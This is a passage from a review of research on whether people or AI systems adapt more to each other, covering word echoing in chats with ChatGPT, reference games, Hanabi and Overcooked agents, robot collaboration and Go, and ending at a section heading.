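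Thresholds measured in groups of models are weak evidence about people. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve models through several classic experiments, including a naming game with committed minorities. In the standard version, every copy of a model was given the names in the same order. When each copy was given them in its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models, so some of the apparent coordination came from a shared tendency to choose names by their position in the list. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiments. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulated societies can support only exploratory claims.

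A convention can also change without a committed minority pushing for it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a large laboratory study in which people's preferences drift away from a norm while pressure to conform keeps them following it. Something similar could happen with language if people slowly came to prefer an AI's phrasing to their own.

### Consistent and variable speakers

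Speakers can be committed to a usage without meaning to be, because their grammar leaves them no choice. In 2019 Olga Fehér, Nikolaus Ritt and Kenny Smith published experiments with a small invented language that had a marker for singular nouns. Some participants learned the marker as compulsory and others as optional. On their own, those who learned it as optional used it less often than they had heard it, but they used it more when talking to a partner who always used it. Their partners hardly changed, so the pair became more regular. This is probably because speakers who learned the marker as optional can use it more often without breaking a rule, while those who learned it as compulsory can't leave it out without breaking one.

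Smith et al. propose a similar imbalance for complexity, in which speakers of a more complex language adapt to a partner's simpler one. Experiments with invented languages have also found that the more competent partner simplifies during the conversation. The effects of complexity and consistency could oppose each other, but in both cases the party with more options adapts, since a fluent speaker can drop an ending but a beginner can't supply one she never learned.

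These experiments paired people with other people. If the same pattern holds with machines, a language model should give way whenever its user has only one way of saying something, because its training has covered nearly all the alternatives. The user should give way where she varies between forms and the model almost always chooses one. Which side gives way could therefore differ from one feature of language to the next within a single conversation.

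### One model and many people

So far the machine has had one partner or been one player among many. A widely used assistant talks to millions of people, so it can match its average user without matching any individual. Suppose half of its users always say "mug", half never do, and the assistant says it half the time. Retraining the assistant on everyone's speech would not change how often it says "mug", because it already matches the average. But each user is 50 percentage points away from it. If they all keep shifting a little toward the assistant and don't shift back, they will all end up saying "mug" half the time, and the average will be the same even though only the people have changed.

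A widely connected source can also influence people who never use it. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this in their supplement with a noisy voter model, in which 2,000 simulated speakers choose between two synonyms by copying one another. Each speaker has six neighbours on average, and 10 per cent of speakers start out using the word that the AI favours. At each step, a random speaker usually copies a random neighbour. Half a per cent of the time, the speaker ignores the neighbours and picks a word afresh, with a 10 per cent chance of picking the favoured one. These fresh picks are the "noise", and they keep pulling the population back toward its original usage.

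After a hundred generations, the researchers add a hub, a single source that always uses the favored word. It becomes an extra neighbour to between 0.5 and 10 per cent of the speakers, chosen at random. For comparison, they also run the model with an ordinary speaker who always uses the word but has only the usual six neighbours. The hub raises use of the word much more than the ordinary speaker does, even among speakers with no direct link to the hub.

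A rough calculation shows why. A speaker linked to the hub has seven neighbours, so she copies the hub about one time in seven. If a fraction *f* of speakers are linked, about *f*/7 of all choices come straight from the hub, against 0.005 that come from the fresh picks. Ignoring the way neighbours cluster together, the share using the favored word should settle near

(0.005 × 0.1 + *f*/7) / (0.005 + *f*/7).

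This gives about 21 per cent when the hub reaches 0.5 per cent of speakers, 43 per cent when it reaches 2 per cent, and 77 per cent when it reaches 10 per cent. The result is a weighted average of the hub's usage and the original usage, much like the meeting point of the two learners. The hub has so much influence because speakers spread its word by copying one another, and only the rare fresh picks counteract it.

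The direction of convergence is built into the model, since the hub never adapts. Real developers do change their AI models, and Yakura and colleagues found that later GPT models stopped overusing "delve". The simulated speakers also ignore where a word comes from, whereas podcast speakers used "delve" less once it had become known as a ChatGPT word. Finally, the model has only one hub, and the effects of several assistants that overused different words would partly cancel out.

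The rule speakers use to copy each other matters most. A speaker who copies a single neighbour can pick up a rare word from one encounter, so the word doesn't need to reach a threshold. Centola's players followed the majority of what they remembered. Under that rule, a speaker who hears the hub one time in seven, and whose other neighbours use the favored word 10 per cent of the time, would hear the word in about 23 per cent of encounters. The chance of hearing it in most of her last twelve encounters would be under 1 per cent. A hub that reached only a tenth of the population would therefore change very little under majority copying.

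Which rule is more accurate probably depends on the convention. People may pick up an appealing word after hearing it once, because others will still understand them, but they would be unwise to drive on the other side of the road until nearly everyone else did. An AI's reach should therefore matter more where people lose little by differing from others.

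## In a conversation, does the person or the model adapt more?

Researchers have tried to measure how much the person and the system each adapt within a single conversation. They studied people first, because early computer systems hardly adapted to anyone.

### Adopting a computer's words

*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) describes two experiments in which students questioned a database in ordinary English, by typing in one and by speaking in the other. Both used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person stands in for the software. A student might ask what college Aida attends and get the answer that the *school* Aida attends is Williams. The student didn't need to change words, since the system had plainly understood "college", but at the next opportunity students switched to the system's word 37 per cent of the time when typing and 58 per cent when speaking.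 If the system first asked whether by "college" they meant "school", the figures rose to 94 and 88 per cent.

Students adopted the system's word less often when other questions came in between, but they still did so 59 per cent of the time in both experiments, counting both kinds of correction. If they had only been repeating a word they had just heard, the effect would probably have faded by then.

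Brennan compared the 58 per cent with results of 46 to 52 per cent from pairs of people matching picture cards, and concluded that people adopt a computer's terms at least as readily as another person's. The comparison is loose because the card figures measure how often pairs kept using a detailed name they had already settled on, even once a plainer one would have been enough, which is persistence more than adoption.

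People may also have followed the computer's wording to avoid errors, because they expected the system to be inflexible. Brennan cites this suggestion from Justina Ohaeri. People have less reason to expect that of a chat assistant. The experimenters had also fixed in advance when the system would change a word, so only the students were free to adapt.

### A measure with a direction

To compare the two sides, researchers need a separate score for each. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used a score that asks how much likelier B is to use some feature of language when A has just used it, compared with B's usual rate:

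score of B toward A = P(B uses it, given that A just did) − P(B uses it).

A positive score means that B converges on A, and a negative one that B diverges.

Suppose a user and an assistant each send 100 messages, and the feature is a quantifier, a word such as "some" or "many". Quantifiers appear in 40 of the user's messages and 60 of the assistant's.

| Who is replying | Replies with a quantifier, after a message that had one | Replies with a quantifier, after a message that had none | Usual rate | Score |
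|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 60% | .15 |
| User | 27 of 60 (45%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 40% | .05 |

The assistant's score is three times the user's. This overstates the difference, however. B's usual rate is an average of the rates in the two middle columns, weighted by how often A uses the feature, so the score can also be written as

(1 − P(A uses it)) × (B's rate after A uses it − B's rate after A does not).

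For the assistant that is 0.6 × 0.25, and for the user 0.4 × 0.125. The assistant is therefore only twice as responsive as the user (0.25 versus 0.125). The rest of the gap comes from the assistant using quantifiers more often, which leaves fewer assistant messages without one to compare against. If every assistant message contained a quantifier, the user's score would be zero however closely the user was following.

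Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee preferred this score to an ordinary correlation because a correlation also counts shared absences. If A says only "What?", which has no article, B's use of an article in reply shouldn't count as a failure to accommodate. They applied the score to nine classes of function words, including articles, pronouns, prepositions and negations. Speakers rarely notice these words, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do. In an older experiment that the paper describes, shopkeepers who were asked "At what time does your shop close?" were more likely to answer "At five o'clock" than just "five o'clock".

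Two people can also sound alike because they are discussing the same topic. To test for this, the researchers skipped a turn and compared each utterance with a later one by the other speaker in the same conversation. The scores dropped for every class of word, so the topic could not explain all of the similarity.

The conversations were more than 220,000 exchanges from film scripts. The characters accommodated one another on all nine classes, though less than people on Twitter did. A screenwriter gains nothing socially when one character echoes another, so the habit seems to be part of people's sense of how dialogue goes. A language model trained to predict human text could presumably learn the habit from that text, without any wish to please its partner.

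### Real chats with ChatGPT

The computer scientist Terra Blevins used the same score in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* to compare ChatGPT with its users. She sampled up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages from WildChat, a collection of about a million that users had agreed to share. She scored function words and common nouns and, where she could, kept only nouns with a synonym, so that the writer had some choice of word. For comparison, she also scored two sets of English conversations between people.

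| English conversations | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT toward its users | .068 | .442 |
| Users toward ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| People in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| People asking for technical help | .022 | .104 |
| People giving technical help | .020 | .103 |

When a user had just used a noun, ChatGPT was on average 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use it too. Users were 14 points more likely to repeat a noun ChatGPT had just used, slightly more than people showed toward each other. ChatGPT adapted more than users did in all eight languages, scoring two to three times as high on function words and three to four times as high on nouns. On most measures, users seemed to treat ChatGPT much as they would another person. Negation was an exception, as users scored .081 while scores in both sets of human conversations were close to zero. ChatGPT scored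 .213 on negation, its highest score for any class of function word in English.

It is harder to say how much more the model adapts, partly because its messages are so long. By the paper's counts, the English chats contain about 430 words and punctuation marks per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in the human conversations, and ChatGPT presumably wrote much of the chat text. A message of several hundred words nearly always contains an article and a preposition, which pushes users' function-word scores toward zero, as the rewritten formula shows. Users may therefore adapt more to ChatGPT than they would to a person, even if their scores don't show it. Message length also limits ChatGPT's scores, since a speaker who uses articles in almost every message can't use them much more often than usual.

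Single nouns are rare enough to avoid most of this problem, but they have another. Someone who asks about a corrupted file will get an answer containing the word "file", but their next question may be about something else. A long answer also has more room than a short question to repeat words from the previous turn. Blevins doesn't report a check like the one with skipped turns, so some of the large gap on nouns probably reflects the difference between asking and answering.

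The data are also limited to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and Blevins did not try to separate the effect of training on human ratings from that of learning to predict text. The human comparison data are only in English, and one dataset consists of dialogues written by language learners, which may not resemble spontaneous talk.

### Models tested on their own

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by keeping one side of the conversation fixed. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, gave sixteen versions of open models the opening of a dialogue between two people and had them write one person's later turns. The other person's turns were already recorded, so only the model could adapt. The researchers could also compare each reply with what the original speaker had said at that point.

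In 44 of 48 tests, the models' replies matched the function words of the preceding turn better than randomly chosen utterances did. The models also reused significantly more of the preceding turn's vocabulary than the human replies did in about 79 per cent of tests. They exceeded people less often on function words, in 10 to 56 per cent of tests depending on the class of function word.

Model versions further trained to follow instructions, as chat assistants are, generally adapted less than versions trained only to predict text, though they repeated more proper names. This fits the idea that models learn much of the habit from human writing. It counts against the simple explanation that models imitate their users because raters reward them for it, though such rewards could still have some effect in particular products.

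Something similar happens with grammar. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, gave copies of GPT-4o different styles of speaking and had them discuss what makes a good day. Grammatical patterns from the first half of a conversation turned up in the other speaker's second half more often than patterns from unrelated conversations did. The effect was about as strong as in recorded telephone calls between people. In one pair of styles that the researchers examined more closely, the copies grew more alike throughout the conversation, and fastest near the beginning. The result shows that a model can adapt its grammar over a long conversation, but because both speakers were GPT-4o, it doesn't show how much the model would adapt compared with a human partner.

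### Steady echoing and slow drift

*Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) also used WildChat but found a different pattern among users. It analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, a later model than those in Blevins's sample, and compared how similar each side's function words were to its own partner's and to those in other conversations. GPT-4o adapted strongly in its first reply and then levelled off. Users moved gradually toward the model over later turns, but only in words such as personal pronouns, not in words tied to the topic.

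Borderline evidence from 500 telephone conversations between people suggests that the partners became less similar as they talked. Blevins found no consistent trend over time for either side. In 22 of 32 tests, the scores didn't change significantly from turn to turn, and the trends she did find went in both directions.

The findings can both be true because the directional score measures whether a reply responds to the message just before it, while Chen and colleagues measured how alike the two sides had become.

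| | User's usual rate of "we" | Rate just after the model uses it | Directional score | Distance from the model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the conversation | 30% | 36% | .06 | 40 points |
| Late in the conversation | 50% | 56% | .06 | 20 points |

The directional score stays the same even though the user has closed half the gap. The reverse can also happen, when a user echoes each message and then immediately returns to old habits. Blevins makes much the same point in a note, observing that steady coordination can add up to growing similarity.

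Other explanations are possible. The two studies used different models and samples, and a trend found only in pronouns could be specific to this set of conversations. People may also use pronouns differently once they move from setting a task to discussing the answer, although the comparison with other conversations should remove any change that all users share. If the drift is real, users resemble the slower party in the earlier calculation.

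### Describing figures to a partner

Echoing a partner's words is harder when something depends on what they refer to. Psychologists test this with reference games, in which one player, the director, describes an object and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. Jones and colleagues used tangrams, abstract figures that are made of simple geometric shapes and look vaguely like people. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten figures, swapping roles and learning whether the matcher had chosen correctly after each round. The AI player was GPT-5.

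| Pair | Accuracy in the first ten rounds | Accuracy in the last ten rounds | Words per description, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

The mixed pairs started at about the level of the AI pairs and improved only slowly. They also reused fewer words from one description of a figure to the next than the human pairs or the AI pairs did.

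Mixed pairs had trouble partly because people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In pairs of people, 68 per cent of descriptions were analogies such as "the ice skater". In AI pairs, only 5 per cent were pure analogies, and the rest consisted wholly or partly of shapes and angles. In mixed games, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not use. They also wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for other people, which made their descriptions more like its own, though they may have been trying harder to be understood.

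Players usually stayed closer to the previous description of a figure if it had worked. But when GPT-5 described a figure to a person, success made no significant difference, even though the same model echoes its users' nouns in chats.

Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use analogies, to keep its descriptions very short, and to shorten them as the game went on. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, and the model now stayed closer to descriptions that had worked. Accuracy rose somewhat, but both accuracy and the reuse of words remained well below the levels of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together. Long messages and a failure to keep descriptions that worked therefore can't fully explain why people and GPT-5 do badly together.

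### The same words for different things

Jones and colleagues favor the explanation that partners need compatible ways of seeing the figures. Suppose a person says "the ice skater" and means the third figure, but the model wrongly chooses the seventh because it looks more like a skater to the model. Later the model might say "the ice skater" to mean the seventh, and the person would choose the third. A count of repeated words would show perfect lexical entrainment despite these errors. Feedback can settle the meaning of one such name, but with ten ambiguous figures there are many chances for this kind of error, and every new or shortened name creates another.

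Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably have much the same idea of what looks like a skater. They resemble the children in Chater and Christiansen's account, who guess right because other learners guess the same way. On this view, the 99 per cent reflects how alike the two copies are more than how well GPT-5 adapts to a partner.

Small tests in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* support the same conclusion. In the game with pictured baskets, accuracy ranged from 77 to 92 per cent across rounds when GPT-5.2 played with another copy of itself, but from 8 to 63 per cent when it played with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The figures are rough because each mixed combination had at most two runs, but they suggest that two different models can communicate as badly as a model and a person.

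Repeating a partner's words can hide a misunderstanding. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a puzzle in which a helper describes pieces that a worker must find among 24 similar ones. The AI workers sometimes just repeated the helper's ambiguous description when saying which piece they had picked. The helper can't tell from this which piece the AI chose, and may take the repetition for agreement.

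The main basket experiment went less well than the tangram game. Each player kept the same role for four rounds, and only pairs of people improved significantly, from 80 to over 90 per cent accuracy. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some people asked questions and then gave up. When the person described the baskets to the model, accuracy started low and didn't rise.

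Two copies of GPT-5.2 also got worse at the basket game, whereas copies of GPT-5 had mastered the tangrams. Members of both teams investigated this conflict in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), where copies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 played the basket game under two sets of instructions. When told only to be informative but concise, both models stayed wordy. When told explicitly to shorten and reuse descriptions, GPT-5.5 used about three-quarters fewer words, settled on fixed labels such as "tall cylinder", and was still 97.5 per cent accurate in the last round. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models were following an instruction, whereas people shorten their descriptions because they can tell what a partner already understands. The two sets of instructions differed in other ways, so the instruction to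 shorten descriptions may not account for the whole effect.

Accuracy was high this time, even under the vaguer instructions. One likely reason is that the models could look back at the pictures from earlier rounds, which they couldn't do in the original basket game. Without them, a model has a record of the words but not of what they referred to.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which introduced the puzzle, has more evidence than these results on who adapts when a person and an AI settle on a name. People and the AI, GPT-4.1, each played both helper and worker. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, people were more likely to adopt expressions proposed by the AI than the AI was to adopt theirs, the opposite of the direction in WildChat. However, partners reused each other's words only weakly, and less as the rounds went on. Perhaps people changed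 their wording because the AI was poor at repairing misunderstandings, which would match Ohaeri's explanation from the 1990s.

### Meeting at a word

In another game, two players try to write the same word, with nothing to look at. Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, had 20 people play it with each other and with GPT-4o. Each player starts with any word, and after each round they see each other's words and write again until they match. Neither may reuse a word. In one game, the person began with "sunshine" and the model with "cellar", and both wrote "door" in the seventh round.

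People reached a common word in 78 per cent of games with another person and 72 per cent of games with GPT-4o, but the difference was not significant. Games with GPT-4o took longer, averaging 8.4 rounds compared with 6.4 for games between people. People also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when playing with GPT-4o than when playing with another person.

Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved further toward the person's word than a human would, and that people noticed and let it do so. That would make sense, since two players who both jump to the other's position merely swap words. But the evidence is incomplete. People didn't stay significantly closer to their own last word with GPT-4o than with a human, and they described both kinds of partner's strategy in much the same way. GPT-4o may simply have had less usual associations, which would slow the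 game regardless of who adapted more. The games also came from only 20 people, each playing many times.

The researchers sometimes told players that a human partner was an AI, or the reverse, and this made no detectable difference. Players seem to have responded to how their partner played, regardless of what they believed it was. If the same holds in ordinary chats, a model that readily adopts its user's wording may reduce how much the user adapts.

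Within a single conversation, the model probably adapts its wording and style more than the person does, though the change usually doesn't last beyond the conversation. WildChat provides the most direct evidence for this, and the tests on models alone make it more credible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The evidence doesn't cover agreement about what words refer to. People and models often fail to reach that kind of agreement, and when they do reach it, people may adapt more.

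## In cooperative games and tasks, whose way of playing prevails?

In a cooperative game, a partner who misreads one move can make the team lose, whereas little harm is done if a person keeps saying "mug" to an assistant that says "cup". Researchers have used two cooperative games, Hanabi and Overcooked, to test how well people play with AI agents, the programs that choose a player's moves.

### How self-play produces private conventions

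In the card game Hanabi, all players share one score. Each player sees her partner's cards but not her own. The cards come in five colours, numbered one to five, and the team has to lay down each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong cards end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Because each hint takes up a turn, good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning, such as "play this card now".

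The rules don't determine that extra meaning. Developers often train agents by self-play, in which one program controls both players and training reinforces choices that led to high scores. Suppose that early on, one player happens to hint "blue", the other happens to play its newest card, and the card scores. Training strengthens both habits, until a blue hint means "play your newest card". The partner is always a copy, so no game penalises the choice of blue. Another training run could just as easily give red that meaning. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, and any such code works equally well among copies whichever arrangement they use.

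Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how poorly agents play together when they have learned different codes. They trained twelve agents by the same method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

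### Other-play

Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine higher-scoring levers, but strangers have no way to agree on which. If both pick from the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so two strangers who both see this score 0.9 every time. It works like Grand Central Station in Schelling's puzzle, except that its point value makes it stand out, so the strangers need no shared culture.

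Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's "blue" may be the other's "red". A code that depends on blue then usually fails, and training favours strategies that work under any labels.

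Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also had to learn to predict which cards were playable, the average was 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Some private codes survived other-play. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which shuffling the colours can't disrupt.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent. Neither side had much time to change in a single game, so the difference mostly reflects which agent played more like people from the start.

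### Cooks who collide

People had more time to adapt in an earlier experiment. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points.

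Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population of agents that played together. To train a third kind, they recorded about sixteen games between two people in each of five kitchens, trained a program to imitate the players, and used that program as the agent's training partner. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent.

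The agent trained with the imitation scored highest in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of the other two agents in the rest. Its overall lead over each of them was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it did better with a person than two people did together. But Carroll and colleagues had discarded 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance.

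They also observed that in a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction during a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In a cramped kitchen, the agent always took the same path to the serving counter, and people learned to keep clear of it. The agent trained with the imitation tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when fetching soup.

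A self-play agent of this kind is committed, as described earlier, and the person adapts to it. The agent trained with the imitation had done much of its adapting before the game, and to people in general. It couldn't learn a particular partner's habits, or plan for the partner to learn the agent's, because the imitation never learned.

Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation and did not count how often each side yielded. The team's score doesn't show who adapted, since it can rise whichever side does. There is some indirect evidence that people adapted. The self-play agents fell further behind when paired with a simulated person, which couldn't learn, than when paired with real people. The researchers suspect that real people had worked out how to get good results from the agents, although the simulation also differed from real people in other ways.

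### A robot that decides whether to lead

Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues designed robots that take into account a person's willingness to adapt. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a person and a robot carry a table and can turn it clockwise or counter-clockwise. If they disagree, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. Her adaptability, α, is her readiness to do so. The researchers assume that she judges the robot's intention from its last few moves, since she has little time to think.

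The robot has to estimate α from what she does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people are adaptable and switch with probability 0.8 at each step, while the other half are stubborn and switch with probability 0.2. The robot therefore starts with a 50 per cent estimate that she will switch. It keeps to its own direction for two steps, and she doesn't switch. An adaptable person would resist twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a stubborn one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The odds that she is stubborn are now 16 to 1, and the chance that she switches at the next step has fallen to about 24 per cent. The robot should now follow her direction unless its own is much better, but it should keep leading someone who seems adaptable.

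In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), participants used a joystick to make a robotic arm clear two bottles off a table, choosing beforehand which to take first. The researchers then made the other bottle the robot's best target, as it would be if, for instance, taking the chosen one first would make the robot drop the other. In some conditions, they warned participants that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might ignore their inputs. Participants did the task three times, and the researchers interviewed those who had changed strategy. Because everyone had stated their choice at the start, it was easy to see who switched.

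*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises this work along with experiments on carrying objects and on moving around people. Teams performed significantly better when the robot could lead or follow than when it only followed, and people trusted the two kinds of robot about equally. The paper attributes the improvement to the many people who adapted to the robot. In the bottle task, though, the researchers had defined the robot's target as the better one, so anyone who switched to it improved the result. The task shows that people will often follow a robot with a better plan, but not whose plan would prevail if both were equally good.

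### Playing with stand-ins for people

Testing agents with people is expensive, so researchers increasingly use programs that imitate people. For a public benchmark, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained four of these programs on more than 147,000 games from a Hanabi website. They first trained the programs to imitate the players, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for straying from human play. The programs react to what happens during a game, but their parameters never change. Dizdarević and colleagues call this "one-sided adaptation", and because of it the benchmark can't show people learning an agent's habits over many games.

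| Agent playing with the stand-ins, two-player games | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Another copy of the stand-in | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 |
| Agent trained with an imitation of people | 19.41 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the website's conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |

Off-belief learning came closest to the stand-ins' own score without using any human games. It first trains an agent to take its partner's moves at face value, then lets the agent read more into them in stages. The agent and the stand-ins were both fixed, so neither learned the other's conventions, but they still scored well together.

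DeepSeek-R1, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken, did relatively better in three-player games, averaging 14.6 points, but it played only 100 games in each condition. The benchmark's scores aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because it gives zero to a team that makes three mistakes. Dizdarević and colleagues also say they have not yet tested the stand-ins in games with people.

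An earlier study, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), tested two agents with human partners. The agents scored higher than human experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar players. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better than the agents when paired with another expert. Many players prefer to play with people they know so that they can discuss and refine their strategies after a game.

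Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measure conventions more directly than a team score can. For each card played, they calculate the exact probability that it will fail, given only the visible cards and the literal meaning of the hints. If players fail less often than predicted, they are probably inferring more from the hints than their literal meaning. People on the Hanabi website failed 26 percentage points less often than predicted. The gap was 22 points for the most advanced off-belief agent and less than 2 for the simplest.

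People were furthest ahead after hints that pointed to one card but were meant to indicate another. When such a hint was a colour, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points and the advanced agent beat it by 14. The website's community teaches players a system of conventions, so beginners elsewhere may play quite differently. Fukushima and Puphal compared people playing with people and agents playing with agents. Using the same measure in games that people and agents play together could help show whether people had stopped giving such hints or the agent had begun to act on them.

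### Recent games with people

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) designed an agent to work with partners who adapt to it. In their version of Overcooked, each of two cooks has to contribute an ingredient, and they must settle on one of three recipes without talking. To keep the cooks from endlessly switching recipes in response to each other, the researchers first made agents that never adapt, trained partners to adapt to those agents, and then trained the main agent with the adaptive partners. The main agent learned when to wait and when to take the initiative.

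In a test with 25 people, the agent completed the task more often than earlier agents did. It also adapted more during a round, and people rated it as more responsive. Successive choices of recipe can show which side switched, so this task is better for studying who adapts to whom than one that yields only a score. But evidence that one agent adapts more than another doesn't establish how much the people adapted.

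Many studies ask people for their impressions instead. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 participants played one game of Overcooked with each of six agents and rated statements such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions." A player who has learned to keep out of an agent's way may find the game going more smoothly and think the agent adapted.

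Short games also leave people little time to adapt, whereas they might learn a real assistant's habits over months. Rounds lasted 45 seconds in *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), where agents designed to be better partners outscored self-play agents in all but one kitchen. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games, partly to compare how well agents adapted within a game.

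The wider literature has the same gap. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identified eight works in which the AI adapted to people, twelve in which people adapted to the AI, and seven in which both did. Only eleven of the works it covered followed people beyond a single episode. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't show that people adapt more often than AI systems do.

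### Language models invent conventions too

Language models can have the same trouble as self-play agents, even without having practised the game. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can turn on a light as a signal without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also opt out for a point or less. If the players haven't agreed on what the light means, a guess based on it averages zero points, so the first player's best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5.

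In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Both models treated their own interpretation as the usual or natural one in their written reasoning. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, although the copies had no consistent code to rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, also removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to remove the wall consistently, much like other-play does through training.

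Human language can also give a model useful common ground. In Hayler and colleagues' tests with a hint game that rewards guesses about what words imply, models matched the scores of people in an earlier study and used the same strategies, but their partners were other models. *The Convention Gap* (2026) paired GPT-5.4 and other language models with a rule-based Hanabi agent. The pairs averaged 8.8 points and never scored above 19, but some games ended early and the rules were slightly unusual. DeepSeek-R1 played only with stand-ins. None of these tests shows whether a person would adopt a language model's code or persuade the model to adopt theirs.

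### Go moves that need no partner

In the board game Go, unlike in a cooperative game, a player doesn't need her opponent to understand her moves. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small decision trees in which an agent wrongly assumes that the other player will choose perfectly. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 but gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake. Self-play can therefore produce very strong Go programs even if they make moves that people would never have chosen.

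Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unrecorded moves, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

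The same program evaluated play from every period, so the improvement came from changes in how people played. The direction of adaptation is therefore clearer than in most of the cooperative studies, but the cause is less certain. Players didn't necessarily copy their new moves from a program, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI may have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies.

If professionals did learn from the programs, they had a good reason unrelated to coordination, since a stronger move helps the player who makes it even if nobody else adopts it. In Chater and Christiansen's terms, this is closer to learning about nature than to learning a convention, because the rules of Go determine whether the move is good. The two motives are harder to separate in a shared kitchen, where a cook may take the agent's route because it is shorter or because the agent doesn't move out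 of the way.

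## Has the language people use moved toward the models?

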